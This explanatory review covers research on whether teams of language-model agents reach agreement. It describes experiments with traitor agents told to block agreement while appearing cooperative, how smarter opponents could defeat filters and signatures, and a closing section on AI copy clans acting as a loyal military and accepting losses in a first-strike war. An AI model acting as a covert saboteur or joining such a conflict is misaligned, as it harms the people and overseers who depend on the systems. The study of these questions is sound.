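Researchers have begun to test whether groups of language-model agents can reach agreement by talking to each other. Groups of small models often fail, usually because they stall, even when every agent is honest and every message arrives on time. The theorems don't explain these failures, because a few lines of ordinary code would succeed under the same conditions. Stronger models do better. The largest teams of 2026 worked on problems that required little agreement among the agents.

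### Picking a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) used a very simple task. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sends all the others a proposed number and a short justification, reads the proposals it receives, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all the loyal agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

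If there are no traitors, a program can solve this in one round by having every agent announce its number and then adopt the lowest one announced. The language-model agents had no such rule. Their instructions each round were to look at what most agents were proposing and propose a number that would help, which is little guidance when all the numbers differ.

The researchers ran the game 600 times without traitors, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B:

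| Runs without traitors | Successful |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that traitors may be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, no mention of traitors | 75.4% |

Merely mentioning traitors lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 points, and the agents converged in half the time without the warning. A plausible reason is that suspicious agents tend to vote for another round, though the study didn't test this.

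The researchers then put one to four traitors among eight loyal Qwen3-14B agents. The traitors had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and even one traitor made the success rate collapse. The loyal agents rarely settled on a wrong number, but they usually reached the 50-round limit without agreeing, so the traitors damaged liveness much more than safety.

These traitors were weaker than the ones in the Byzantine generals problem. They couldn't send conflicting messages to different agents, forge an identity or block a message, so all the loyal agents saw the same proposals. A program could have given every loyal agent the same number, however many traitors there were, by taking the median of the first round's proposals. Even with four traitors, the eight loyal agents made up two thirds of the group, enough to end the game on their own.

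Once a traitor joins, the group can't guarantee that the number it picks is one a loyal agent started with. If nine agents announce nine different numbers and any of the agents may be the traitor, then whichever number the group picks may be the traitor's. But this explains few of the failures, because the groups seldom picked any number at all.

Berdoz and colleagues tested only one traitor strategy and two models from one family. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are little evidence of what current models would do.

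### Discarding the extremes

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Fifteen loyal agents had to agree on a number from 0 to 50 within a fixed number of rounds, and each saw only the proposals from the previous round. The traitors worked together, some pushing the numbers up and others pushing them down.

By the 3f + 1 bound, fifteen loyal agents can reach agreement despite up to seven traitors, but these agents often failed with two. At a medium temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are), they agreed in one of ten trials with two traitors and in three of ten with four. At a higher temperature, they never agreed with either two or four traitors. With six traitors, they failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

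Anand and Pappas then added a filter from 1980s research on approximate agreement. To cope with f traitors, each agent sorts the proposals it has received, discards the f lowest and the f highest, and passes only the rest to the model.

Suppose five loyal agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 27, and two traitors propose 48 and 49. The average of all seven numbers is about 30.6, which is higher than any loyal agent proposed. Discarding the two lowest and the two highest leaves 23, 25 and 27, which average 25. A traitor's number can remain only if it lies within the loyal agents' range. Two of the discarded numbers must be at or below it and two at or above it, and because there is only one other traitor, at least one number in each pair came from a loyal agent.

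With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every trial. In one test, Anand and Pappas set it to discard the six highest and six lowest numbers regardless of how many traitors there were. Even groups with no traitors benefited, agreeing in all ten trials compared with six of ten without the filter. Discarding twelve of about fifteen proposals leaves only two or three from the middle, so most of the selection happened before the model saw any of them.

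The filter also kept working with more than seven traitors, where there is no theoretical guarantee. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound only means that some strategy can defeat the group, and these traitors didn't use one. They didn't know about the filter, and they pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes.

Traitors could do more harm if they could send different numbers to different agents. The traitors in the experiment couldn't, because each of them broadcast a single number to everyone. Suppose there are six agents and two are traitors, which is one traitor too many. Two loyal agents hold 20 and the other two hold 27. The traitors send 20 to the agents that hold 20, and 27 to the agents that hold 27. After discarding two numbers from each end, an agent that holds 20 has only 20s left and an agent that holds 27 has only 27s left, so no loyal agent ever changes its number.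 Adding a seventh, loyal agent would break the deadlock. If it held 20, the agents that hold 27 would be left with 20, 27 and 27, and if they took the average, their numbers would start to fall.

The filter made less difference in a second network, where some agents could not talk to each other directly. A filtering method can provably handle up to four traitors in that network. Within that limit, the agents mostly agreed even without the filter, so the filter had little to improve.

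### Why these failures are not the theorems at work

The impossibility theorems show that every protocol fails under some pattern of faults and delays. In these two experiments, a particular protocol, made up of a prompt and a small model, failed under patterns that other protocols can handle. Every message arrived and the rounds were synchronous, so neither the coordinated attack problem nor the FLP theorem applies. Anand and Pappas describe the result as a gap between what prompted agents do and what a resilient rule would do, "not a contradiction of the theory".

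The successes don't contradict the theorems either. A group that agrees in ten trials out of ten could still plausibly have a true success rate as low as 72 percent. And a test against one kind of traitor shows little about the worst kind, which the theorems are about.

The two kinds of failure need different responses from a designer. If a theorem rules out a guarantee, the designer has to change the assumptions or accept a weaker guarantee. If an agent has only failed to follow a sensible rule, the designer can give it a better rule or a better model, or let ordinary software apply the rule.

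### Dividing up the work

Stronger models also have trouble coordinating when they have to organize themselves. Mieczkowski and colleagues studied programming teams that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and found that team members overwrote one another's files. Each team had twenty subtasks, such as the functions of a mathematics library. In some jobs nearly all the subtasks were independent, while in others most formed a chain, each depending on the one before.

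The researchers measured speedup, the time one agent needs for the whole job divided by the time the team needs. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so a typical team took about 14 percent longer than one agent. The self-organized teams also sent more messages, had more rounds in which an agent talked but finished nothing, and failed many more tests.

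Even a perfectly organized team can only speed up the part of a job that its members can do at the same time. If that part is a fraction p of the work and there are s agents, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

For five agents and a job that is 90 percent parallel, the speedup limit is about 3.6. On such jobs with preassigned subtasks, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the limit, but teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. On the jobs with long chains, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens on average for a speedup of only 1.13.

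Letting agents choose their own work did have one advantage, which was that faster agents could take over from slow ones. With fixed assignments, everyone who depends on a slow agent must wait for it. In a typical round, the slowest agent finished 2.6 seconds after the average when the researchers assigned the work, and 1.4 seconds after it when the agents chose. The saving was much too small to make up for the conflicts, but it might matter more for jobs where some agents take hours.

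*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups, dividing data among 2 to 100 agents that each had to work out the same answer about the whole, such as the largest number or a fully sorted list. Across 1,620 runs, the average share of agents with the right answer was 36.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Next. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share fell from 61 percent in pairs to 18 percent in groups of 100.

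Larger groups also had more data to process, so part of this decline has nothing to do with coordination. On the simplest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent that held all the data succeeded 96.7 percent of the time with the amount given to pairs and 20 percent with the amount given to groups of a hundred. Teams of the same model succeeded 82 and 10 percent of the time. The need to coordinate therefore lowered the success rate by about a sixth for pairs and about half for groups of a hundred.

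The agents were good at finding a sensible pattern of communication. When they needed the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent, which is close to the best arrangement. On the hardest tasks this backfired, because the collecting agent received more data than it could handle. Liu and colleagues classified what went wrong in a sample of runs, some of which had several problems:

- In 37 percent, agents answered before they had heard from enough others. In one run with a hundred agents, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28.
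- In 30 percent, the agents gave different answers. One group of a hundred gave twelve answers to the same question, although 86 of its members agreed.
- In 29 percent, agents received all the data and made a mistake in the calculation.

Ordinary protocol software prevents early answers by counting replies. In Paxos, the program waits for a quorum, so a copy running it doesn't judge whether it has heard from enough others.

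A widely cited figure is weaker evidence than it seems that coordination is the main problem for agent teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports that a 2025 study of more than 1,600 runs traced 79 percent of failures to specification and coordination instead of the underlying model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) attributes about 42 percent to specification and 37 percent to agents working at cross purposes. Specification problems, such as unclear instructions, can also defeat an agent that works alone. The same review notes that teams often did barely better than single agents.

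### Agreeing without a discussion

Some models coordinate well when they don't have to negotiate. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) describes agents that sometimes choose the same goal and must each work out separately who should have it. Across 8,511 conflicts, mostly between two agents, five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90 percent of the time. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, agreed on the first attempt 99 percent of the time. Two Llama models performed so badly that their teams were slower than teams using a simple program with no language model.

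A fixed rule that gives the goal to the lowest-numbered agent would produce agreement every time, but teams that used a model's judgment finished between 0.28 and 2.76 steps sooner on average than teams with that rule. The model's judgment is therefore better when an occasional clash only wastes a few steps. The rule is better if a single disagreement would be disastrous, because even 99 percent agreement would leave about ten disagreements in a thousand conflicts.

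Agreement of this kind doesn't require identical models, provided the agents have seen the same things. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents developed shared conventions through repeated interaction. The researchers then showed 240 of these agents' histories to two models from other companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance. The histories came from a period when agents within each group still often disagreed. Since different models nearly always made the same choice when given the same history, much of that disagreement probably came from the agents' different experiences.

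Conversely, agents built on one model, which otherwise have nothing to quarrel about, can split if someone tells them that they differ. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an election in which researchers told each agent in its prompt which family of models it belonged to, sometimes falsely. The agents still had no leader by the ninth round. One Qwen model that had been told it was a GPT model urged a colleague to join "a unified Gpt front" against a rival Qwen group.

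Sending more messages does not reliably help agents complete shared tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models on long tasks that agents had to complete together. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, about 44 per task, but came third, completing 36 percent of tasks, behind Gemini 3 Flash with 52 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 45 percent. Tasks that required close coordination were among the hardest, with success rates from 0 to 50 percent depending on the model. Even for the best model, fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success.

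None of these four was the strongest model of its day. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) did use the strongest ones, covering thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Agents working on separate prediction tasks chose to communicate through a message board that they had not been told to use. Willingness to share information is useful for coordination, but these agents didn't have to reach a joint decision, so the study doesn't show whether they could.

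### Proposed remedies

Several groups have tried to protect teams of agents from traitors by combining language models with methods from distributed computing. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, wanted to avoid leaders, since a traitorous leader can waste a whole round and each round is slow when agents have to write. Their system, DecentLLMs, works in three steps:

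1. Worker agents answer the user's question separately.
2. Evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency, and broadcast their scores.
3. Software combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

Like an ordinary median, the geometric median resists a minority of extreme values. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer after the researchers added six traitors. When they added a seventh, the traitors' answer won. A separate weakness was that even the honest evaluators ranked a wrong answer above some correct ones.

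On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a method in which two thirds of the agents must approve a leader's answer and 50 for one that needs only a majority. But Jo and Park did not run the other two methods in full. They assumed that the leader's answer would always be a mediocre one with just enough support to pass, which favours DecentLLMs. Their timing comparison also assumed the worst case for the other methods, with one traitorous leader after another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many traitors there were, while the other methods slowed down with each additional traitor.

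*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter that discards extreme values so that it works on answers in ordinary language, which have no highest or lowest. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It discards up to F of the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, and then revises its answer in light of the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds. Claiming to be certain doesn't help a traitor, because each agent relies only on its own scores.

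The researchers compared the new method with an earlier one that relies on each agent's stated confidence, and had the traitors always claim full confidence. Four agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a strong model of 2026, worked on competition mathematics problems with three traitors. A majority of the loyal agents reached the right answer on 93.3 percent of the problems with the new method, compared with 10 percent with the earlier one.

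However, the loyal agents had solved every problem before they started talking, so the new method could only limit the harm from listening to the others. Weaker agents gained more. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of weak agents using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from about 43 percent to between 55 and 60 percent, and the stronger agents working with them also improved slightly.

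Three traitors out of seven is more than the 3f + 1 bound allows, but the result doesn't contradict it. The agents were trying to be right, and each could check a mathematical answer for itself, which would be impossible with a report about a stretch of wall that only one of them had seen. The traitors could also only repeat a weaker model's answers with false confidence. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well agents can judge answers, since an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 91 model calls per question for seven agents and six rounds.

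*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) is about the resources agents use to reach agreement rather than about traitors. Software outside the agents decides which of them talk to each other. While the five agents disagree widely, they all talk to one another. Once the disagreement is small enough, each talks only to its two neighbours in a ring, which uses fewer tokens.

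If the agents do move towards the average of what they hear, the designer can calculate in advance how many rounds and tokens they will need. If each agent in the ring gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, the disagreement shrinks by at least 46 percent in each round, and less than 1 percent of it remains after eight rounds. This guarantee assumes that every agent takes part in every round, that messages arrive without delay, and that positions can move gradually closer. Copies that must choose between attacking and holding have no position in between, so they would need a further rule to turn a number into a decision.

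### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The very large agent teams of 2026 avoided most of these difficulties because of the problems they worked on and the way people organized them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the best-known case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

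OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. After a smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had received this help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

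The groups didn't have to agree on whether the statement was true, and it helped that they pursued opposite answers. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours putting it into a form that a computer could check step by step. Nobody needed a vote to accept the result, because one correct proof was enough even if thousands of other agents had been on the wrong track.

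The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, an average of roughly 270 each. A single vote in which every agent wrote individually to every other would have taken about 100 million messages. Most agents therefore probably heard from only a small part of the group, unless many of the messages were broadcasts. OpenAI doesn't describe how agents within a group settled disagreements, so the project provides little evidence about whether 10,000 agents could reach a decision that has to be unanimous.

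Anthropic's search for new enzymes was also easy to divide because, under the CALM theorem, looking for a pattern in separate parts of a database needs no coordination. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. The search found an enzyme system associated with repeated stretches of DNA, a pattern resembling that of the gene-editing system CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported in October that the discovery had become controversial.

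## Can greater intelligence get round the limits?

No amount of intelligence can get round the impossibility theorems while their assumptions hold. The theorems cover every protocol, including ones nobody has invented yet, and they hold however much a member can compute. But a more intelligent group can often change the assumptions, and it can avoid many failures the theorems don't cover.

### The same history leads to the same action

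A copy can act only on its starting value, the messages it has received and the time on its clock. Call all of this its history, h, and let g be the rule that turns a history into an action. If two situations r and r′ give the copy the same history, it does the same thing in both:

$$h(r) = h(r') \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(r)) = g(h(r')).$$

Greater intelligence means a better g, but this holds for every g. (If the copy tosses coins, its chance of taking each action is the same in both situations.) Each proof relies on situations that some member can't tell apart:

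- Coordinated attack: the copy that sent the last message sees the same things whether or not it arrived.
- Byzantine generals: without signatures, a lieutenant hears the same conflicting reports whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying.
- FLP: the other copies hear nothing from a silent copy, whether it has crashed or is only slow.
- CAP: a copy that is cut off hears nothing, whether or not the other side has changed the record.

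Fischer and colleagues described each member by a function that gives its next state and messages, and they didn't require that a computer be able to calculate it. Their theorem therefore applies even to an imaginary machine that could solve problems no computer can, such as predicting whether any given program will stop.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe protocol design largely as moving a group efficiently to higher levels of knowledge. At first the facts may be scattered among the copies, so that no copy knows the answer but the group could work it out together. A good protocol gathers the facts quickly. But over unreliable links, no protocol can produce common knowledge that the group lacked at the start.

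A clever copy may still catch a liar that a dull one would believe, perhaps because a forged report contains an odd detail. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof is about a traitor who makes no such mistakes. The odd detail makes the proof's two histories different, but as Lamport and colleagues pointed out, the lieutenant can't tell them apart if the traitor lies consistently.

### Software development as a consensus problem

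*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a 2026 blog post by kirancodes, gives the fullest version of this argument for AI. It is subtitled "AGI can't save you from it" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The author, who researches software verification, was answering colleagues who saw little point in building languages and tools to coordinate agents because they expected the next generation of models to coordinate well without them.

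The post models a programming project as follows. A user gives a prompt P, such as a request for an app to track recipes. Many different programs would satisfy it, and Φ(P) is the set of all of them. Each of n agents writes one component, φᵢ, and the project succeeds if all the components fit a single program in the set:

$$\exists\,\varphi \in \Phi(P)\ \text{such that every } \varphi_i \text{ refines } \varphi.$$

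The agents' choices constrain one another. If one agent picks a networking library, the agent that assembles the app has to design it around how that library delivers data. A more detailed prompt would leave fewer choices open, but according to kirancodes, a prompt that left none would already be a program.

The post then applies the FLP theorem. An agent may not read a message until it has finished thinking or running a tool, so message delays have no fixed limit. Agents can also crash, which here includes starting a command that never ends. So however intelligent the agents are, they can't guarantee both that the software will be sound and that they will eventually agree on it. The post's example of failing to agree is a common loop in which agents keep reversing each other's design decisions.

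In applying the Byzantine bound, kirancodes treats an agent that misunderstands the prompt as a traitor and gives the condition for agreement as n > 3f + 1. The correct condition is n > 3f, or equivalently n ≥ 3f + 1. The post's formula would require five agents to tolerate one traitor, but four are enough. The next sentence of the post correctly puts the limit at (n − 1)/3 misunderstandings.

The model also leaves out the validity condition, without which the FLP theorem doesn't apply. Agents building an app all start with the same prompt, and often any consistent set of choices will do. They could agree without sending a message by following a fixed rule, such as taking the first suitable library in alphabetical order. The theorem becomes relevant when the right choice depends on something only one agent has discovered, such as that a library fails on older phones. Large projects involve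 many such discoveries, so the model fits much of the work but not all of it.

### Do real agents meet the assumptions?

Most real delays have a limit, or an operator can set one, for example by cutting off any agent that takes more than ten minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that practical protocols assume partial synchrony for this reason, and kirancodes calls that assumption the standard escape from FLP. The theorem alone is therefore little reason to expect trouble among agents in one well-run data centre. But a time limit can stop an agent that was about to finish, and its replacement may make different design choices.

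The post also suggests letting agents that share a machine check its list of running programs, which would act as a failure detector. The author acknowledges that an agent on the list can still be stuck in an endless command.

FLP covers only deterministic protocols, and some critics objected that language models usually choose their words at random. One reply was that computers make these random choices with deterministic generators, so the theorem still applies. It does apply in the sense that, once the seeds are fixed, some pattern of delays will prevent a decision, but a network that can't predict the generators is very unlikely to keep producing that pattern. Random wording alone doesn't ensure a decision, though. Ben-Or's copies toss coins at one particular step, when their votes are split, and the proof that they will almost surely decide depends on the rest of the protocol.

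The argument is weakest where it compares a misunderstanding to a traitor. The traitor in the proof tells different members different things and picks the most damaging lies, whereas an agent that has misread the prompt will usually tell everyone the same thing. If that agent also follows the protocol, it isn't faulty, and the group can agree even if every member has misread the prompt. kirancodes concedes that the traitor model is "a little conservative", and that voting won't help much when there are so many possible programs to vote for.

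The post also goes too far in concluding that consensus is impossible once too many agents misunderstand. Above the bound, no protocol can guarantee agreement against every possible behaviour, but the group may well still agree if the faults are ordinary mistakes. The bound is higher if the agents can sign their messages and message delays have a known limit.

Critics pointed out a more likely danger, that copies of one model will misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way and then quickly agree on the wrong program.

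Tests can catch some of these mistakes. kirancodes proposes using them to turn misunderstandings into something closer to crashes, since an agent whose work fails a test can stop or try again instead of passing the work on. This could help a great deal, because under partial synchrony a hundred copies can survive 49 crashes but only 33 traitors. But it works only for mistakes the tests detect, and an agent that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. In 21 percent of the failures, there was no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

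A single supervisor that decides everything solves the agreement problem while it is working, because the others only have to follow its decisions. According to the post, agents working in parallel will still make conflicting changes, and when the supervisor accepts one of them, some of the others' work is lost. Losing this work doesn't make agreement impossible. The theorem becomes relevant only if the supervisor may stop, because the others then can't tell whether to replace it or wait.

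Relying on a supervisor can also make a team fragile. In the experiment with faulty messages, teams of equals still completed 53 percent of their tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3 percent. The equals did better because information lost on one route could still arrive by another.

Another objection is that the theorems also apply to people, who have still built projects as large as Linux. This is true, and kirancodes doesn't claim that large projects are impossible. Better models may remove most everyday coordination problems, as skilled human teams do, so the colleagues who advised waiting could be right in practice. But better models can't provide a guarantee that a theorem rules out. In the post, kirancodes accepts that smarter agents may "shrink the constants" but says they can't remove the bounds.

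### What a more intelligent group can change

An intelligent group can start by looking for work that needs little agreement. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, observes that programming agents have shown that many tasks need no coordination. For tasks that do, Meiklejohn recommends adapting the tools of distributed computing, such as data types that merge without conflict.

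A good planner may also reorganize a job so that more of it can be done in parallel, for example by deciding how the components will connect before anyone writes them. Amdahl's law would still apply, but the maximum speedup would be higher. In an example from Mieczkowski and colleagues, the maximum speedup is twofold if half of the job has to be done in sequence, and twentyfold if only 5 percent does.

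The group can also improve its links and messages. If the enemy has a 1 percent chance of jamming a link all night, adding a second link with the same but independent risk cuts the chance of losing both to 0.01 percent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that messages between language-model agents have no formal types, so software can't reject one that makes no sense. A fixed format would make some errors easy to catch.

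Finding and expelling traitors is another way to stay within the bound. Suppose 33 of a hundred copies are traitors, the most that the group can survive without signatures. If it expels ten of them, 90 copies remain with 23 traitors, well below the new limit of 29. But if it expels one loyal copy by mistake, 99 copies remain with 33 traitors, one more than they can survive. In general, after expelling a traitors and b loyal copies, the group is within the bound if

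$$n - a - b > 3(f - a), \quad\text{that is,}\quad b < n - 3f + 2a.$$

For this group, b can be at most 2a, so each traitor it expels makes up for two mistaken expulsions. A shrewd group could therefore act on fairly weak evidence. But the loyal copies must agree on whom to expel while the traitors are still taking part, so they need to act before the traitors exceed the limit.

Greater intelligence can also produce more efficient and reliable protocols. Human researchers have already greatly reduced the number of messages needed, and AI researchers may reduce it further, but no protocol can use fewer than the proven minimum.

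Agents can already plan some of their own coordination. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language for specifying who sends what to whom. A language model can write a plan in it while the system is running. Ordinary software then checks the plan and derives each agent's instructions from it, which guarantees that the agents will never all be waiting for one another. The paper leaves for future work what to do when a model never replies. The FLP theorem applies in that situation, and no planning language can remove the limit it sets without timeouts or some other added assumption.

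Where certainty is impossible, a more intelligent copy can make better guesses. Suppose again that a joint victory is worth 1 and a lone attack −100. Copy A should attack only if it is more than about 99 percent sure that copy B will attack too. If A has sent ten messages and thinks that each had an independent one-half chance of getting through, it will be 99.9 percent sure and attack. If A also realizes there is a 1 percent chance that jamming blocked messages all night, its confidence falls to 98.9 percent. Attacking is then worth about −0.11 on average, so A should hold. The better estimate improves A's decision, even though A still doesn't know whether the messages arrived.

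### What a more intelligent opponent can change

Greater intelligence also helps an opponent, because the worst cases in the proofs rarely happen by accident. An opponent that knew the protocol, could see the copies' states and controlled the message delays could use Gafni and Losa's method to compute an endless run, in which the copies never reach agreement, and then make it happen.

Traitors that understood Anand and Pappas's filter could also have told lies that stayed within the range of plausible numbers. A group that has done well against clumsy opponents may therefore do much worse against clever ones, even if its own members have also improved.

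Randomness limits this advantage. However intelligent an opponent is, it can't predict a truly random coin toss, so it can't plan its delays around a shared coin that nobody has tossed yet. A protocol that is safe against every pattern of delays and lies that its assumptions allow stays safe against a cleverer opponent. The main danger is that the opponent will find a way to break those assumptions.

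### Signatures assume that forging is too hard

Only the assumption about signatures depends on computing power. A signature is a piece of data, and Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty machine could in principle produce any piece of data. Designers therefore cannot rule out forgery, but they can make it extremely unlikely. Their method depends on whether they expect accidents or an intelligent enemy.

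Lamport and colleagues gave a simple signature scheme for accidental faults. Messages are numbers smaller than P, a power of two. Each member has a secret odd number K, and signs a message M by calculating the remainder when M × K is divided by P. If P = 16 and K = 5, the signature on message 3 is 15. The other members check it using the number 13, because 5 × 13 = 65 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. They multiply 15 by 13 to get 195, which leaves a remainder of 3, the original message.

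A machine that malfunctions at random has only a 1 in P chance of producing the right signature, or about 1 in 18 billion billion if P is 2⁶⁴. But an intelligent traitor could forge signatures easily, because anyone who knows the checking number, 13, can recover the secret number, 5, by working out which number gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 13. Lamport and colleagues therefore treated protection against a "malicious intelligence" as a problem for cryptography.

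Modern signature schemes let anyone check a signature without giving them a practical way to recover the secret key used to sign. Whether recovering the key is practical depends on the opponent's mathematics and computers. If an opponent found a fast way to forge signatures, a single traitorous leader in HotStuff could produce all 67 signatures needed for a certificate, then send half the group a certificate for "attack" and the other half one for "hold". An enemy intelligent enough to find such a method could therefore destroy a guarantee the copies relied on.

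*In Silico Benchmarking of Detectable Byzantine Agreement in Noisy Quantum Networks* (2025) describes classical agreement protocols in general as typically dependent on hard computing problems, and so vulnerable to an enemy with unlimited computing power. That is true of signed protocols, but the method with oral messages works with up to 33 traitors in a group of 100, however much computing power they have. It requires every copy to know who sent each message. Lamport and colleagues suggested fixed lines between members for this, because a shared network would pass messages through machines that might be faulty. Copies that communicate over the internet would normally use cryptography to identify senders, so they would depend on hard computing problems even without signed messages.

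### Quantum communication

Quantum communication can relax the Byzantine bound by giving the generals new equipment. Generals of any intelligence could use this equipment, and no amount of intelligence would produce the same effect without it.

*Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) describes an early scheme from 2001 for three generals. They share many sets of three entangled particles, with each general holding one particle from every set. When they measure a set in the same way, each gets 0, 1 or 2, and no two get the same number. Each general therefore has a private list of random numbers that is linked to the others' lists.

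A commander can use its list to back up an order. If 0 means "hold" and 1 means "attack", the commander orders an attack by sending "1" along with every position where its list has a 1. Each lieutenant checks that its own list has no 1 at those positions.

Now suppose a traitorous Lieutenant 2 wants to claim that the order was to hold. It has to name the positions at which the commander has a 0. If there are 300 positions, there should be about 100 of these. Lieutenant 2 can work out about 50 from its own list and the commander's message, but it has to guess the rest. Each guess has a one-half chance of naming a position at which Lieutenant 1 has the 0, which would expose the lie. The chance of getting 50 guesses right is

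$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 10^{-15}.$$

This doesn't refute the theorem about three generals, because the scheme guarantees less. If one general cheats, the others may detect an inconsistency and give up without carrying out the order, whereas the original problem requires them to obey a loyal commander.

*Beating the Fault-Tolerance Bound and Security Loopholes for Byzantine Agreement* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) later described a method that goes beyond the usual limit for larger groups. It tolerates nearly half the members being traitors and doesn't need entanglement. It uses quantum signatures, whose security rests on physics instead of on the difficulty of a calculation, so even an enemy with unlimited computing power couldn't forge them. Ordinary signatures already allow 49 traitors in a hundred when delays have a known limit, so the advantage over them is this protection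 against forgery.

Quantum equipment doesn't help with lost messages or a split network. Measuring one of a pair of entangled particles can't send information to whoever has the other, so copy A can't use them to find out whether copy B received its order. The particles give both copies matching random numbers, but identical lists handed out before the copies separated would do the same. Random numbers can help copies get round the FLP theorem, and Ben-Or and Avinatan Hassidim designed a quantum version of the shared coin in 2005.

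Experiments with quantum Byzantine agreement have been small so far. *Distributed Quantum Information Processing* (2025) lists demonstrations from 2008, 2016 and 2024. The earliest used four entangled photons, and the latest, reported in *Experimental Quantum Byzantine Agreement on a Three-User Quantum Network with Integrated Photonics* (2024), connected three users. Entangling many particles at once is hard, so some newer designs use only pairs. *In Silico Benchmarking of Detectable Byzantine Agreement in Noisy Quantum Networks* studies this approach in simulations of noisy networks. *Scalable and Highly Fault-Tolerant Circular Quantum Byzantine Agreement* (2026) proposes a design intended for larger groups. A hundred AI copies that needed signatures today would still have to use ordinary ones.

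## How much would these limits hold back AI copies in a conflict?

Captured members and broken links would limit a force of AI copies, just as they limit any army. These limits matter most when many copies must act at the same moment on fresh information, and least when each copy can do useful work alone. Some writers still expect copies to coordinate far better than people, mainly because copies would want the same things.

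### The case for copies

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal. Human organizations waste effort because their members have different purposes, and a copy clan would avoid that.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how such a group could stay loyal. The paper is about emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. An operator saves one emulation, tests its loyalties in staged situations, and makes as many copies of the saved version as needed. Each copy works briefly, and a fresh one replaces it before experience can change its values. Shulman thought this could produce an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force".

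A force of AI copies might also accept losses that people would not. Shulman imagined a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would see that as a disaster, but copies that already accept routine deletion could treat those losses as normal and replace the dead copies afterwards.

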